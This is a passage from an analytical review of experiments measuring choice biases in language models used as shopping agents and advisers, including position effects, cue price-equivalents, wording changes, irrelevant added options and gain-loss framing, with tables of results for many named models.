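During the study, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release. The model's top-row coefficient rose from −0.07 to 0.59, so a slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top row. The products were the same, but the Fitbit Versa watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, and different brands of office lamp and toilet paper became the most popular. Gemini's coefficient also rose without any announced update, from 0.34 in early August 2025 to 0.66 in late September. The coefficients for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 barely changed.

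Telling the models to disregard position reduced its effect only a little. The top-row coefficient fell from 1.25 to 1.04 for Claude Sonnet 4, from 1.08 to 0.98 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.66 to 0.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Allouah and colleagues call the change for Claude statistically insignificant, but the drop is more than three standard errors, so the instruction probably has a small effect.

Telling the model that the user was price sensitive had a much larger effect. Claude's top-row coefficient halved to 0.60 and its price coefficient tripled to −5.64, so the price increase that a top-row position could offset fell from about 105% to about 11%. For GPT-4.1, it fell from 97% to 7%. Some position bias remained, but it cost the customer far less.

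Allouah and colleagues tested whether position effects come from the way models read screenshots by sending the same products as a text list, without pictures, in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Claude Sonnet 4's odds of choosing a product were 7.5 times as high when it was listed first as when it was listed last, and GPT-4.1's were 2.9 times as high. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third position, with odds 2.0 times as high. The effect therefore does not require pictures. Its size is harder to compare between the two versions, because the list version asked for the choice before the explanation and the screenshot version asked for the explanation first.

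### How much the bias varies across models

In tests from 2026, position effects ranged from almost nothing to nearly total. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), the average model recommended a hotel 2.1 percentage points less often in second place than in first, and 3.7 points less often in fifth. Most models were close to neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points, so the average describes hardly any of the models well.

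The direction of the order effect also varies by model. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) studied which of two software tools a model picks to carry out a request. When the listings were identical, the first tool's share was 72 percentage points higher than the second's for two small OpenAI models. In another test, with two neutral descriptions, OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models chose the first tool 80% to 97% of the time, while Claude chose it 21% of the time. Order mattered most when the listings gave the model no basis for choosing, just as it mattered most in portfolio choices when the options had nearly equal utility.

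Some newer models seem steadier when there is a right answer. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) measured how often models still made the correct recommendation after a change in presentation. Changing positions shifted Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 1 point in one test and 2 points in another, and lowered GPT-4o's by 8 points in one task.

Evidence on position effects in long lists conflicts. In an experiment with 48 songs in random order, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that most models spread their choices almost evenly over the list, and that people favored particular positions more than the models did. *Overwhelmed by Choice* found that answers bunched increasingly toward the front as lists grew to 160 candidates, especially for smaller models. Its tasks required finding a correct answer, so a model that stopped looking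 early would pick from the front. Choosing a song requires no such search, which may explain the difference.

### Pages and offers that come one after another

An agent, meaning a model that can click and type as well as answer, often opens product pages one after another, so "first" refers to time instead of place. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models this way with ABxLab, a tool that alters web pages before the agent sees them. Each agent had two products open in separate tabs and had to put the better one in the cart. The researchers used 50 pairs of real listings in each of three conditions. Ratings and prices differed as they did in the shop in the first condition, ratings matched in the second, and both matched in the third.

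The table gives the change in a product's chance of selection, in percentage points, when the agent viewed it first instead of second.

| Chooser | Ratings and prices differ | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +89 | +92 | +93 |
| GPT-5 | +17 | −2 | −5 |
| o3 | +13 | −1 | −4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | +6 | −16 | −27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | −11 | −47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | −38 | −24 |
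| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35 | −54 | −43 |
| 30 people | +4 | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product almost regardless of what it was. Most of the other models favoured the second, usually more strongly when the ratings matched. This fits the pattern of order having more influence when the options differ less in other ways. However, the matched conditions used newly selected pairs, and products with the same rating and price still differ in brand and features.

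Reasoning did not reliably remove the order effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly reacted to order in Ge and colleagues' lotteries, where it could decide by calculating the average payoff. In the purchase task, the products had equal ratings and prices, so it had no such calculation to make, and viewing a product second raised that product's chance of selection by 47 percentage points.

One possible reason for favouring the second product is that the agent is already on its page when it finishes comparing. Buying the first product means switching back, and the prompt told agents to avoid unnecessary actions. Cherep and colleagues did not test this explanation. In a smaller check with three products, all six models tested were less likely to choose the first in the list, by 16 to 37 points.

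*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which AI assistants shop for customers and other AI agents represent restaurants or building contractors. An assistant searches, exchanges messages with businesses, receives proposals and pays for one. When the search returned three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each place in the list about equally often. But Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the third business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

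The order in which proposals arrived affected assistants' choices far more than the order of search results did. Assistants accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time. GPT-4.1 was the least extreme, accepting the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13%.

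Taking the first offer is harmless if all the offers are equally good, so these rates alone do not prove that customers lost anything. In a separate experiment in the same market, total customer welfare (the value of meeting the customers' needs minus the prices paid) fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3. It fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists lead assistants to contact unsuitable businesses and then accept their early proposals, but they did not isolate the effect of that step. If they are right, businesses that reply quickly would win customers from sellers with better offers. Shuffling the search results would not help, because the assistant pays before it has other offers to compare.

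### Pricing a cue

Odds ratios, percentage points and accuracy losses are hard to compare with one another, and none of them expresses a bias in money. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) does so, using 113,472 trials. The paper defines a cue as anything in the presentation that might favour one product, such as a sentence about its popularity. A cue's price-equivalent is how much more the product with the cue must cost for a model to choose it only half the time.

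In one example, two similar sets of headphones have the same $129.99 price, rating and specifications, but one description ends with the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." The prompt asks which set the model would recommend, "Left" or "Right". The researchers then raise the price of the set with the sentence by 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 18% and 26%, and repeat the question 24 times at each price. The product with the sentence comes first in half of the trials, and each product carries the sentence equally often. The researchers do this for six pairs of products, plot the average share of recommendations for the product with the sentence at each price, and draw a straight line between the two points on either side of 50%.

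At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the "best-selling" product in all 144 trials. Its share fell to half at a premium of 12.9%, or about $17 on these headphones, which is the cue's price-equivalent. GPT-4o also chose a product 99% of the time at equal prices when a sentence said that each unit has a serial number printed on the housing, but it stopped choosing that product at a premium of 2%. Choice rates at equal prices would have made the two sentences look equally powerful. Six of the cues won at least 95% of the time at equal prices, and their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

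A choice rate of 50% can be just as misleading. As with the portfolios, when option order is counterbalanced, a model that always takes the first option has the same 50% rate as one that chooses at random. Raising the price of the product with the cue changes neither rate.

The price sweep tells the two apart when it uses identical products and no cue at all. All seven models in the main dataset nearly always took the first product when the prices were equal. They differed in how much more the first one could cost before they switched:

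| Model | Price of the first slot | Chose the dearer of two identical products at +10% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 3.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | 35% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | over 80% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | over 80% | 50% |

When the products are identical, the first four models pay a premium of at most 3.2% for the option in the first slot. Values near 1% mean only that the model switched before the first step of the sweep, which was 2%. Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 (8B) barely reacted to price, so no premium in the sweep outweighed their preference for the first slot. Llama 3.1 (8B) chose the first option in about 97% of trials, and Buecheler and colleagues leave it out of their comparisons between models.

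The first slot is worth more when the products differ. Buecheler and colleagues calculated each cue's price-equivalent separately for the first and second slots. For GPT-4o, "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 25.7% in the first slot and 13.1% in the second. The "best-selling" sentence was worth 16.2% and 10.1%, and "Only a few left in stock" 6.1% and 0.9%. These gaps are larger than the 1% that GPT-4o would pay for the first slot between identical products. As in the portfolio study, the premium is a ratio, the feature's effect on choice divided by the model's sensitivity to price. With identical products, each percentage point of extra price lowered GPT-4o's log-odds of choosing a product by about 1.1. With the "best-selling" sentence on one card, the drop was about 0.3, so the same preference for the first slot offset a larger premium.

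The same reasoning helps reconcile the two shopping studies. Allouah and colleagues found that the top row offset a 91% price rise for GPT-4.1, while Buecheler and colleagues found that the first slot offset a rise of about 1% for GPT-4o. The studies used different models and layouts, and the models also differed in how strongly they responded to price. On Allouah and colleagues' page of eight varied products, a one-percentage-point change in price changed GPT-4.1's utility by only 0.016. The value of position depends on the task, so neither figure applies generally. Position bias will cost the customer very little money when a model compares close substitutes on price alone, but it can cost a lot when the model chooses among dissimilar products with no stated budget.

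The pooled estimate for both slots is the point where the average of the two curves crosses 50%. This generally differs from the average of the points where each curve crosses 50%. For the "Only a few left" cue, the pooled estimate is 1.6%, while the two crossings average 3.5%. The pooled figure describes a shop that shows each order half of the time. If a shop always lists one seller first, the first-slot figure applies to that seller.

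### How precise a price-equivalent is

Buecheler and colleagues retested six cues under four wordings of the request, such as "Help a shopper who is looking for" the product instead of "A customer wants to buy" it. The four popularity claims, from "A popular choice" to "The #1 best-selling model", ranked in the same order under every wording, but the sizes of their effects changed. The "best-selling" sentence was worth between 10.2% and 17.7% to GPT-4o, and the "#1" sentence between 16.4% and 24.7%.

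Part of this drift is noise. The researchers measured the original request, one of the four versions, twice. The estimate for the "best-selling" sentence was 12.9% the first time and 12.0% the second, but the estimate for a sentence about how many buyers keep the product fell from 22.3% to 17.2%. Estimates for that sentence ranged from 14.0% to 19.3% across the four versions, so repeating the same prompt changed the estimate about as much as rewording it did.

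The size of the effect also varies by product. The pooled estimate for the "best-selling" sentence is 12.9%, but estimates for the six individual pairs range from 10.0% to more than 26%. Wording matters as well. In a further test on a single pair, the price-equivalent ranged from 2.3% to 8.0% across twelve truthful rewrites of one full description, with the facts and cues unchanged. Buecheler and colleagues recommend trusting the ranking of cues and rough size bands but not exact percentages, which seems right because the method uses six pairs per category.

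The newest model in their audit, tested on 30 September 2026, was Jev, which TypeSafe AI designed to return a probability for each option instead of text. Like GPT-4o, Jev did not choose an identical product that cost 10% more, but position had a large effect once a cue was present. The "#1" sentence was worth more than 26% in the first slot and 4.2% in the second. Sending the product details as a structured object instead of ordinary text raised the value of the "best-selling" sentence from 2.0% to 10.8%.

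### Information or mere presentation

Paying more for a product because it is in the first slot is clearly an error when the shop assigns slots at random. Paying more for a product labeled "chosen by over 10,000 customers" may be reasonable, because popularity is some evidence of quality. The price-equivalent measures both effects in the same unit, but it cannot by itself show which are mistakes. The table gives the price-equivalents for headphones, as a percentage of the price.

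| Cue | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Best-selling, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| #1 best-selling, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 15.1 |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0 or less | 0.0 | 0.0 |
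| 9 in 10 buyers keep it, against 1 in 10 returns it | 22.3 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 9.3 | 0.0 |

Several results suggest that GPT-4o was responding to content. The sentence about audio experts was worth 1.9% on a coffee machine, while "Recommended by coffee experts" was worth 21.6%. GPT-4o also ignored changes of format that didn't change the facts, treating "25% of shoppers" as equal to "1 in 4 shoppers" and a rating of 4.8 out of 5 as equal to 9.6 out of 10.

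The effect in the last row of the table is harder to defend. Saying that 9 in 10 buyers keep a product is equivalent to saying that 1 in 10 returns it, yet GPT-4o would pay 22.3% more for the product with the first wording. By McKenzie and colleagues' argument, a seller's decision to mention returns might be a sign of a problem. But the premium is as large as the one for being the top seller with 100,000 customers, and Llama 3.3 (70B) would pay no premium for the same difference in wording.

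Sellers' claims can mislead a model, even when the claims would be informative if true. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, adding a claim such as "Sold 50k+ units" cut the accuracy of shopping recommendations by 18.5 to 24.5 points across the models tested. Changing a product's position barely affected Gemini 3 Pro, so unverified sales figures are the larger risk for that model.

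Platforms can have the same influence through their badges. On the mock shop page, an "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's share from 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiment assigned the badge at random, so it predicted nothing, but the models could not know that. When the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 to ignore position and said that the user was price sensitive, the badge had almost no effect on either. Cherep and colleagues similarly found that endorsements lost nearly all their influence when the prompt said that the user distrusted expert recommendations, and that the models followed them almost every time when it said that the user valued them. The response to badges looks more like a default for when the customer has stated no preference than a fixed tendency.

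Sellers can exploit that gap by rewording a listing without adding any claim about sales or experts. Allouah and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a product's features and its competitors' sales and asked for a better title. The new titles raised market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, though three quarters of the title changes made no statistically significant difference. In one of the largest gains, a mousepad's share rose 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 after its new title moved the words "PU Leather", "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" toward the front. The same title added about 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2 with Gemini.

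## Rewording, gain-loss framing and added options

Rewording a whole question favours neither option, unlike improving one product's title, so a consistent chooser should ignore the rewording. Buchanan and Foster tested whether their seven open-weight models do so by giving them the same pairs of portfolios in three wordings.

### One portfolio question in three wordings

The original prompt, which produced all the estimates of risk aversion so far, described each portfolio in a full sentence beginning "Option A offers" or "Option B offers". A compact version cut each description to a label and two figures, in the style of "A: expected return = 5%". A neutral version kept full sentences but replaced "Option" with "Portfolio", "offers" with "has" and "choose" with "select". The figures were the same in all three versions and the model had to answer A or B, so description invariance requires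 the same risk-aversion parameter, β, for each. The table gives the estimates, with each model's rank in brackets (1 is the most risk-averse).

| Model | Original | Compact | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 (1) | 0.0043 (4) | 0.0043 (4) |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 (2) | 0.0002 (7) | 0.0058 (1) |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 (3) | 0.0065 (1) | 0.0051 (2) |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 (4) | 0.0050 (2) | 0.0032 (6) |
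| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 (5) | 0.0044 (3) | 0.0050 (3) |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 (6) | 0.0039 (5) | 0.0021 (7) |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 (7) | 0.0033 (6) | 0.0036 (5) |

The most cautious model is different under each of the three wordings. Llama 3.1 (8B) ranks second in caution under one wording, last under another and first under the third. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.57 between the original and neutral wordings, 0.14 between the original and compact ones, and −0.04 between the compact and neutral ones. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 (8B) vary much less across wordings than the other models.

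In the earlier example, one portfolio has an 8% return and a 15% standard deviation, and the other has 10% and 25%. A chooser with a β above 0.0046 should take the safer one. By these estimates, four of the seven models prefer the safer portfolio under the original wording, two under the compact wording and three under the neutral wording. Gemma 2 prefers it under all three wordings, the two Qwen models never do, and the other four switch. Gemma 4 switches even though its β barely changes, because the threshold lies within its narrow range.

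The choice of portfolios affects β less than the wording does. When Buchanan and Foster kept the original wording but drew a random set of pairs, β changed from 0.0114 to 0.0100 for Ministral and from 0.0091 to 0.0096 for Llama 3.1 (8B). Rewording changed Ministral's estimate by 0.0070, although the standard error of the original estimate is 0.0003. A standard error from one prompt measures how well the formula fits the answers to that prompt, not how much the estimate would change under another.

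β is a ratio, which makes some of these swings look larger than they are. The fitted formula has one slope for return and one for risk, and β is the second divided by the first. Both slopes are tiny for Llama 3.1 (8B). Under the original wording, the riskier portfolio's extra return adds 0.08 to its logit and its extra risk subtracts 0.15. Under the compact wording, the return adds 0.04 and the risk subtracts almost nothing. β falls by a factor of 60, but at temperature 1, with option order averaged out, the model's share of safer choices falls only from 52% to 49%. Near temperature zero, the same change reverses its preference.

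The effect of wording is harder to dismiss for Ministral. Its response to return is about the same under all three wordings, but its response to risk is twice as strong under the original as under either alternative. With only the original prompt, which most of Buchanan and Foster's analysis uses, Ministral appears to be the most cautious of twelve models. Under the other two wordings, it ranks fourth most cautious of seven.

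Rewording also changes position bias. When the two portfolios were identical, Gemma 2 split its probability between the two labels about 60 to 40 under the original wording and 91 to 9 under the neutral one. Ministral split it 96 to 4 under the original wording and 64 to 36 under the compact one. Researchers therefore cannot use the position bias measured under one prompt to correct answers to another. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, however, every model favoured it under every wording.

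Broad patterns in models' choices can also survive rewording. Ge and colleagues replaced the opening words of their lottery prompt ("You will be provided with") with "Here are" or "Please consider" for eight models. The choices of the four reasoning models still correlated strongly with one another (0.82 to 0.99) and much less with those of the four conversational models (0.21 to 0.78). This supports dividing the models into two groups, which is a much coarser claim than a value of β.

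Translation is a more drastic rewording. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), ChatGPT 4o and o1-mini imitated survey respondents choosing between lotteries, and their simulated attitudes to risk differed significantly between English and Chinese prompts. This difference is easier to defend than the one in the portfolio study, because a model imitating a person can reasonably use the language as a clue to who the person is.

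### Adding an option that is worse than both others

Suppose a third portfolio, with a 6% return and a 30% standard deviation, joins the two in the example. It offers less return and more risk than either, so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds between the original two to stay the same. Buchanan and Foster tested this by comparing the logit gap between two portfolios before and after adding such an option. They score the result with an index

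$$I = \frac{2}{1 + e^{|D|}}$$

where D is the change in the gap. If the gap stays the same, the index is 1. If D is 1.1, which means that the odds between the two portfolios have tripled or shrunk to a third, the index is 0.5.

All twelve models scored below 1, from 0.12 for Gemma 4 (31B) to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 (8B). GPT-4o scored 0.30, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.6 Sonnet 0.50 each, GPT-4o mini 0.59 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.80. The GPT and Claude scores are probably somewhat too low, because Buchanan and Foster estimated those models' odds from 50 answers per prompt, and sampling noise in either direction counts as a change in the odds.

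A model scores worse on the index the more strongly it responds to differences in value. Gemma 4's logits move by 1.48 for each point of risk-adjusted return and Llama 3.1 (8B)'s by only 0.04, so a disturbance of the same economic size lowers Gemma 4's score far more. Dividing the shift in logits by this responsiveness, κ, puts the models on a common scale. The shifts below are approximate because they are calculated from each model's average index.

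| Model | Index | Shift in logits | Shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.92 | 0.16 | 4.2 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.82 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.76 | 0.48 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.64 | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.33 | 1.63 | 6.5 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.32 | 1.65 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.12 | 2.73 | 1.8 |

Gemma 4 has the worst index, but its preference shifts the least when measured in points of return. Llama 3.1 (8B) has the best index, but adding the useless third portfolio shifts its preference as much as 4.2 points of annual return would.

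Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's order of preference is fairly stable but the strength of the preference is not. A shift in the logit gap between two options reverses their order only if it changes the gap's sign. Suppose the gap in favour of portfolio A is 4 and the added option raises it to 6. The share of choices going to A rises from 98% to 99.8%. If the gap instead falls from 1 to −1, the share drops from 73% to 27%. The index is 0.24 in both cases, so it does not measure how often the order reverses. For real trade-offs the average gap was 4.2 logits, larger than any shift in the table, so most orders should stay the same. Reversals should be concentrated among pairs that the model values almost equally, where option order also decides the answer.

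Changes in how strongly a model prefers an option still matter when someone uses the probabilities themselves, for example by letting the model trade only when it is at least 90% sure. Adding one more bad fund to the list could then determine whether the trade goes ahead.

The link between position bias and sensitivity to added options is weak across all twelve models, with a correlation of about 0.24. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the two are closely related because models with severe position bias had the lowest scores. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.80 despite giving nearly all its probability to one of two identical portfolios, while Gemma 2 scored 0.33 despite splitting identical portfolios almost evenly.

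Economists who study people usually add a decoy that is worse than one of the original two options but not the other. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) describes the attraction effect, in which adding such a decoy reverses people's ranking of the original options. In the example, a portfolio with a 7% return and a 16% standard deviation would be a decoy, because the safer portfolio beats it on both measures and the riskier one does not. It would make the safer portfolio look good by comparison. Buchanan and Foster's third portfolio is worse than both of the others, so it should not help either one.

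Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured the effect outside finance with a better control for noise. They had Jev, the model that returns a probability for each option, sort texts such as bank customers' questions by topic. For each text, they compared the odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong one, with and without a third label. Identical calls can return different probabilities, so they repeated every call and subtracted the noise. Even a label from an unrelated field, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, shifted the odds by 0.20 to 0.23 logits, compared with run-to-run noise of 0.15 to 0.17. A label resembling the wrong answer took probability mainly from that answer.

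On the bank questions, adding a label that was not a paraphrase of the wrong answer changed Jev's top choice in 5% to 6% of cases, including any changes due to noise. Where both original labels had at least 5% of the probability, the top choice changed in 14% to 16% of cases. The effect of added labels grew with the length of the list and reached about 1 logit with 255 options.

The comparison models suggest that an irrelevant option can shift a model's choice because the model reads all the options together. Qwen3.5-4B read all the labels in one prompt, as Buchanan and Foster's models did, and one added label shifted its odds by 0.7 to 1.1 logits. Kev-4B scored each label separately, and its odds moved by 0.03 at most. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label also removed the effect, but Jev then picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often, because reading the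 options together helps a model tell them apart.

### Lives saved and lives lost

Gain-loss framing describes the same outcomes as either gains or losses. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, each scenario puts 600 people, hectares, units of equipment or thousands of dollars at risk. The safe option saves 200 for certain, and the gamble saves either all 600 or none. In two scenarios the gamble has a one in three chance of succeeding, so both options save 200 on average. In the other two, the chance is between 10% and 50%. A model may reasonably prefer either option, but its choice should not depend on the wording.

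Every scenario came in a gain version ("200 people are saved for certain") and a loss version ("400 people will die for certain"). An earlier design always worded some topics as gains and others as losses, so it could not separate the effect of wording from the effect of topic. Each model answered 120 times per frame at temperature 1, without reasoning first, and the safe option was randomly labeled A or B.

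| Model | Chose safe option, gain wording | Chose safe option, loss wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 |

These framing effects are large and follow the usual human pattern of preferring sure options among gains and gambles among losses. The gap between frames also varied across the original wording and two paraphrases that kept the same frame and figures, by 7 points for the most consistent model and 50 for the least consistent. One pair of sentences therefore gives a poor estimate of a model's sensitivity to framing.

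The two versions are not perfectly equivalent. "200 people are saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and "400 people will die" leaves out that the other 200 live. A reader who takes the first as "at least 200" has a good reason to choose it, and a reader who takes the second as "at least 400" has a good reason to avoid it, so both misreadings push toward the observed effect. The gamble can't be misread this way because its description covers success and failure in both versions. The study raises a similar doubt about its outbreak scenario. These misreadings could explain part of the gap, but only if a model ignores the stated total of 600 and the obvious fate of the rest, which a competent adviser should not do.

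The defence that wording gives the model a hint explains little here, because the wording of both options changes together. The explicit mention of death may have its own effect, however. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read extra information first, nearly all of their remaining gap came from the loss version of the outbreak scenario. This scenario closely resembles a famous problem by Tversky and Kahneman, so the models may have been repeating a familiar answer. The study did not test either explanation.

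Ge and colleagues report that reasoning models are insensitive to gain and loss framing, but their experiment changes the outcomes as well as the words. In one pair of questions, the first offers an 80% chance of winning $5,000 or a sure $3,500, and the second offers an 80% chance of losing $5,000 or a sure loss of $3,500. The gamble is better on average in the first question and worse in the second. Their measure counts a model as consistent if it switches its choice between the two, as anyone who compares averages would. Reasoning models did well, which shows that they calculate averages, but the experiment doesn't test whether they give the same answer when one decision is described in two ways.

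### A 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested that question on reasoning models. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, finance, education and careers, and legal disputes, in which a user asks whether to take an action. In one, the user is considering investing $8,000 of $20,000 in savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. The scenarios also used success rates of 20%, 40% and 80%. Models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain" at temperature 0.

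The recommendation differed between gain and loss wording in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%. In 92% of the changes, loss wording made the advice one step more cautious, moving it from "uncertain" to "no" (1,301 cases) or from "yes" to "uncertain" (681 cases).

| Model | Recommendation changed | Direct reversal between yes and no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
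| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Random variation between answers explains only a small part of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, answers disagreed 7.1% of the time when the same prompt was repeated and 34.3% of the time across the two frames. The reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each changed their advice in about a third of comparisons. Ge and colleagues' lotteries could be decided by comparing averages, but the startup question cannot, because the prompt omits how much the user could win or lose. All seven models are older than their developers' current ones, so the size of the effect in today's models is unknown.

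These two descriptions are more clearly equivalent than the pair about lives saved. A 60% chance that something will happen means a 40% chance that it will not, and reading the numbers as "at least" does not easily change this. By McKenzie and colleagues' standard, the two may still suggest different things. A user who mentions the chance of failure may be worried about it, and a good adviser might answer a worried user more cautiously. That could justify a gentler tone or a question about how much loss the user can bear. But possible worry is a weak reason to advise against an investment that the same model would call uncertain if the user sounded hopeful, since the prompt states the odds and the user has said nothing about their tolerance for risk.

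Most changes involve "uncertain", which suggests that many of these cases were already close to the boundary between two answers. As with option order, a small change to the prompt is then enough to change the reply. A test that counted only reversals between "yes" and "no" would have found almost no changes, although a user told "no" and a user told "uncertain" may well act differently.

### Two descriptions of the same vote

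The largest framing effect comes from a vote about survival in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), where 82 models from 11 families read one of two prompts, 20 times each. In the individual wording, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if less than half of people choose B. In the group wording, those who chose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. Models chose B in 4.3% of replies to the individual wording and 68.8% of replies to the group wording.

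Model families differed widely. The share choosing B went from 0% to 100% for Mistral's models, 0% to 85% for Llama's, 0% to 71% for Claude's and 9% to 71% for GPT's, but only from 25% to 35% for DeepSeek's. Some models, Claude's in particular, often refused to pick a letter, and these refusals count as not choosing B.

Wang and Zhang check that each combination of choices has the same consequences under both wordings. This is nearly true. If exactly half choose B, they are spared under the individual wording, but the group wording doesn't specify what happens to them, though this hardly matters in a large population. The prompts differ more in what they state explicitly. Only the individual wording states that A is safe, which readers of the group wording have to infer, and that every living human must choose.

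A good choice also depends on what everybody else does, and the wording is evidence about that. Someone who thinks others are reading the group wording can expect many of them to pick the option linked to "everyone will survive", so choosing B is fairly safe and helps to protect the others who chose it. Someone who reads the individual wording should expect most people to pick A, which makes B almost certainly fatal. The models' own answers fit these expectations, since if they had been the voters, B would have been fatal under the individual wording and harmless under the group wording. A model that cares about other voters can therefore reasonably answer the two prompts differently, but one that cares only about its own survival should choose A both times, because A is never worse for the chooser.

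The jump from 4.3% to 68.8% is therefore poor evidence that models violate description invariance, and little evidence of how they choose between lotteries or portfolios, where nobody else's choice matters. It also comes from a single pair of texts. Testing 82 models shows that this pair's effect is widespread, but it doesn't show that another pair would have a similar effect.

Models that reasoned first behaved more like the self-interested chooser. Under the group wording, models chose B in 25% of replies with reasoning switched on and 81% of replies without it. Under the individual wording, the shares were 0.3% and 5.4%. The replies with and without reasoning came from different models, so reasoning may not be the cause.

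### Showing both descriptions together

Zhang and colleagues tried to remedy one-sided descriptions by replacing the sentence about the odds with one that gave the chance of success and then the chance of failure. The share of comparisons in which recommendations differed fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as the rate of disagreement between repeated runs of one prompt.

That result is not very surprising, because the gain and loss versions of a scenario are rewritten into the same sentence, so only noise can separate the answers. The experiment shows that rewriting a question before the model sees it removes the frame, which is useful to anyone building an advice service, but it does not show that the model becomes less sensitive to wording. The rewritten sentence names success first, which is also a choice of wording, and the experiment did not test whether naming failure first would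 lead to the same advice.

Zhang and colleagues also kept the one-sided sentences but told the model to work out both probabilities and base its advice on them. The two prompts still differed, so this tested the model. Recommendations changed in 22.8% of comparisons, a third less often than without the instruction but three times as often as from noise alone.

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, models could open two, three or four of seven information cards. A card on benefits stated what each option would keep, and a card on the worst case stated what it would lose. With two cards, the gap between gain and loss framing was smaller for every model than with none. It fell from 62 points to 11 for GPT-4.1, from 69 to 2 for Qwen3 235B and from 79 to 44 for Llama 4 Maverick.

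With two cards, GPT-4.1's share of safe choices under loss wording rose from 38% to 89%. Seeing both descriptions cannot be the main reason for this improvement, because the model opened the benefits card in only 12% of runs and so, under loss wording, rarely read what the safe option would save. The rise probably came in part from the cards it did open, which emphasized the gamble's uncertainty and downside. The change from a one-turn to a two-turn prompt may also have contributed.

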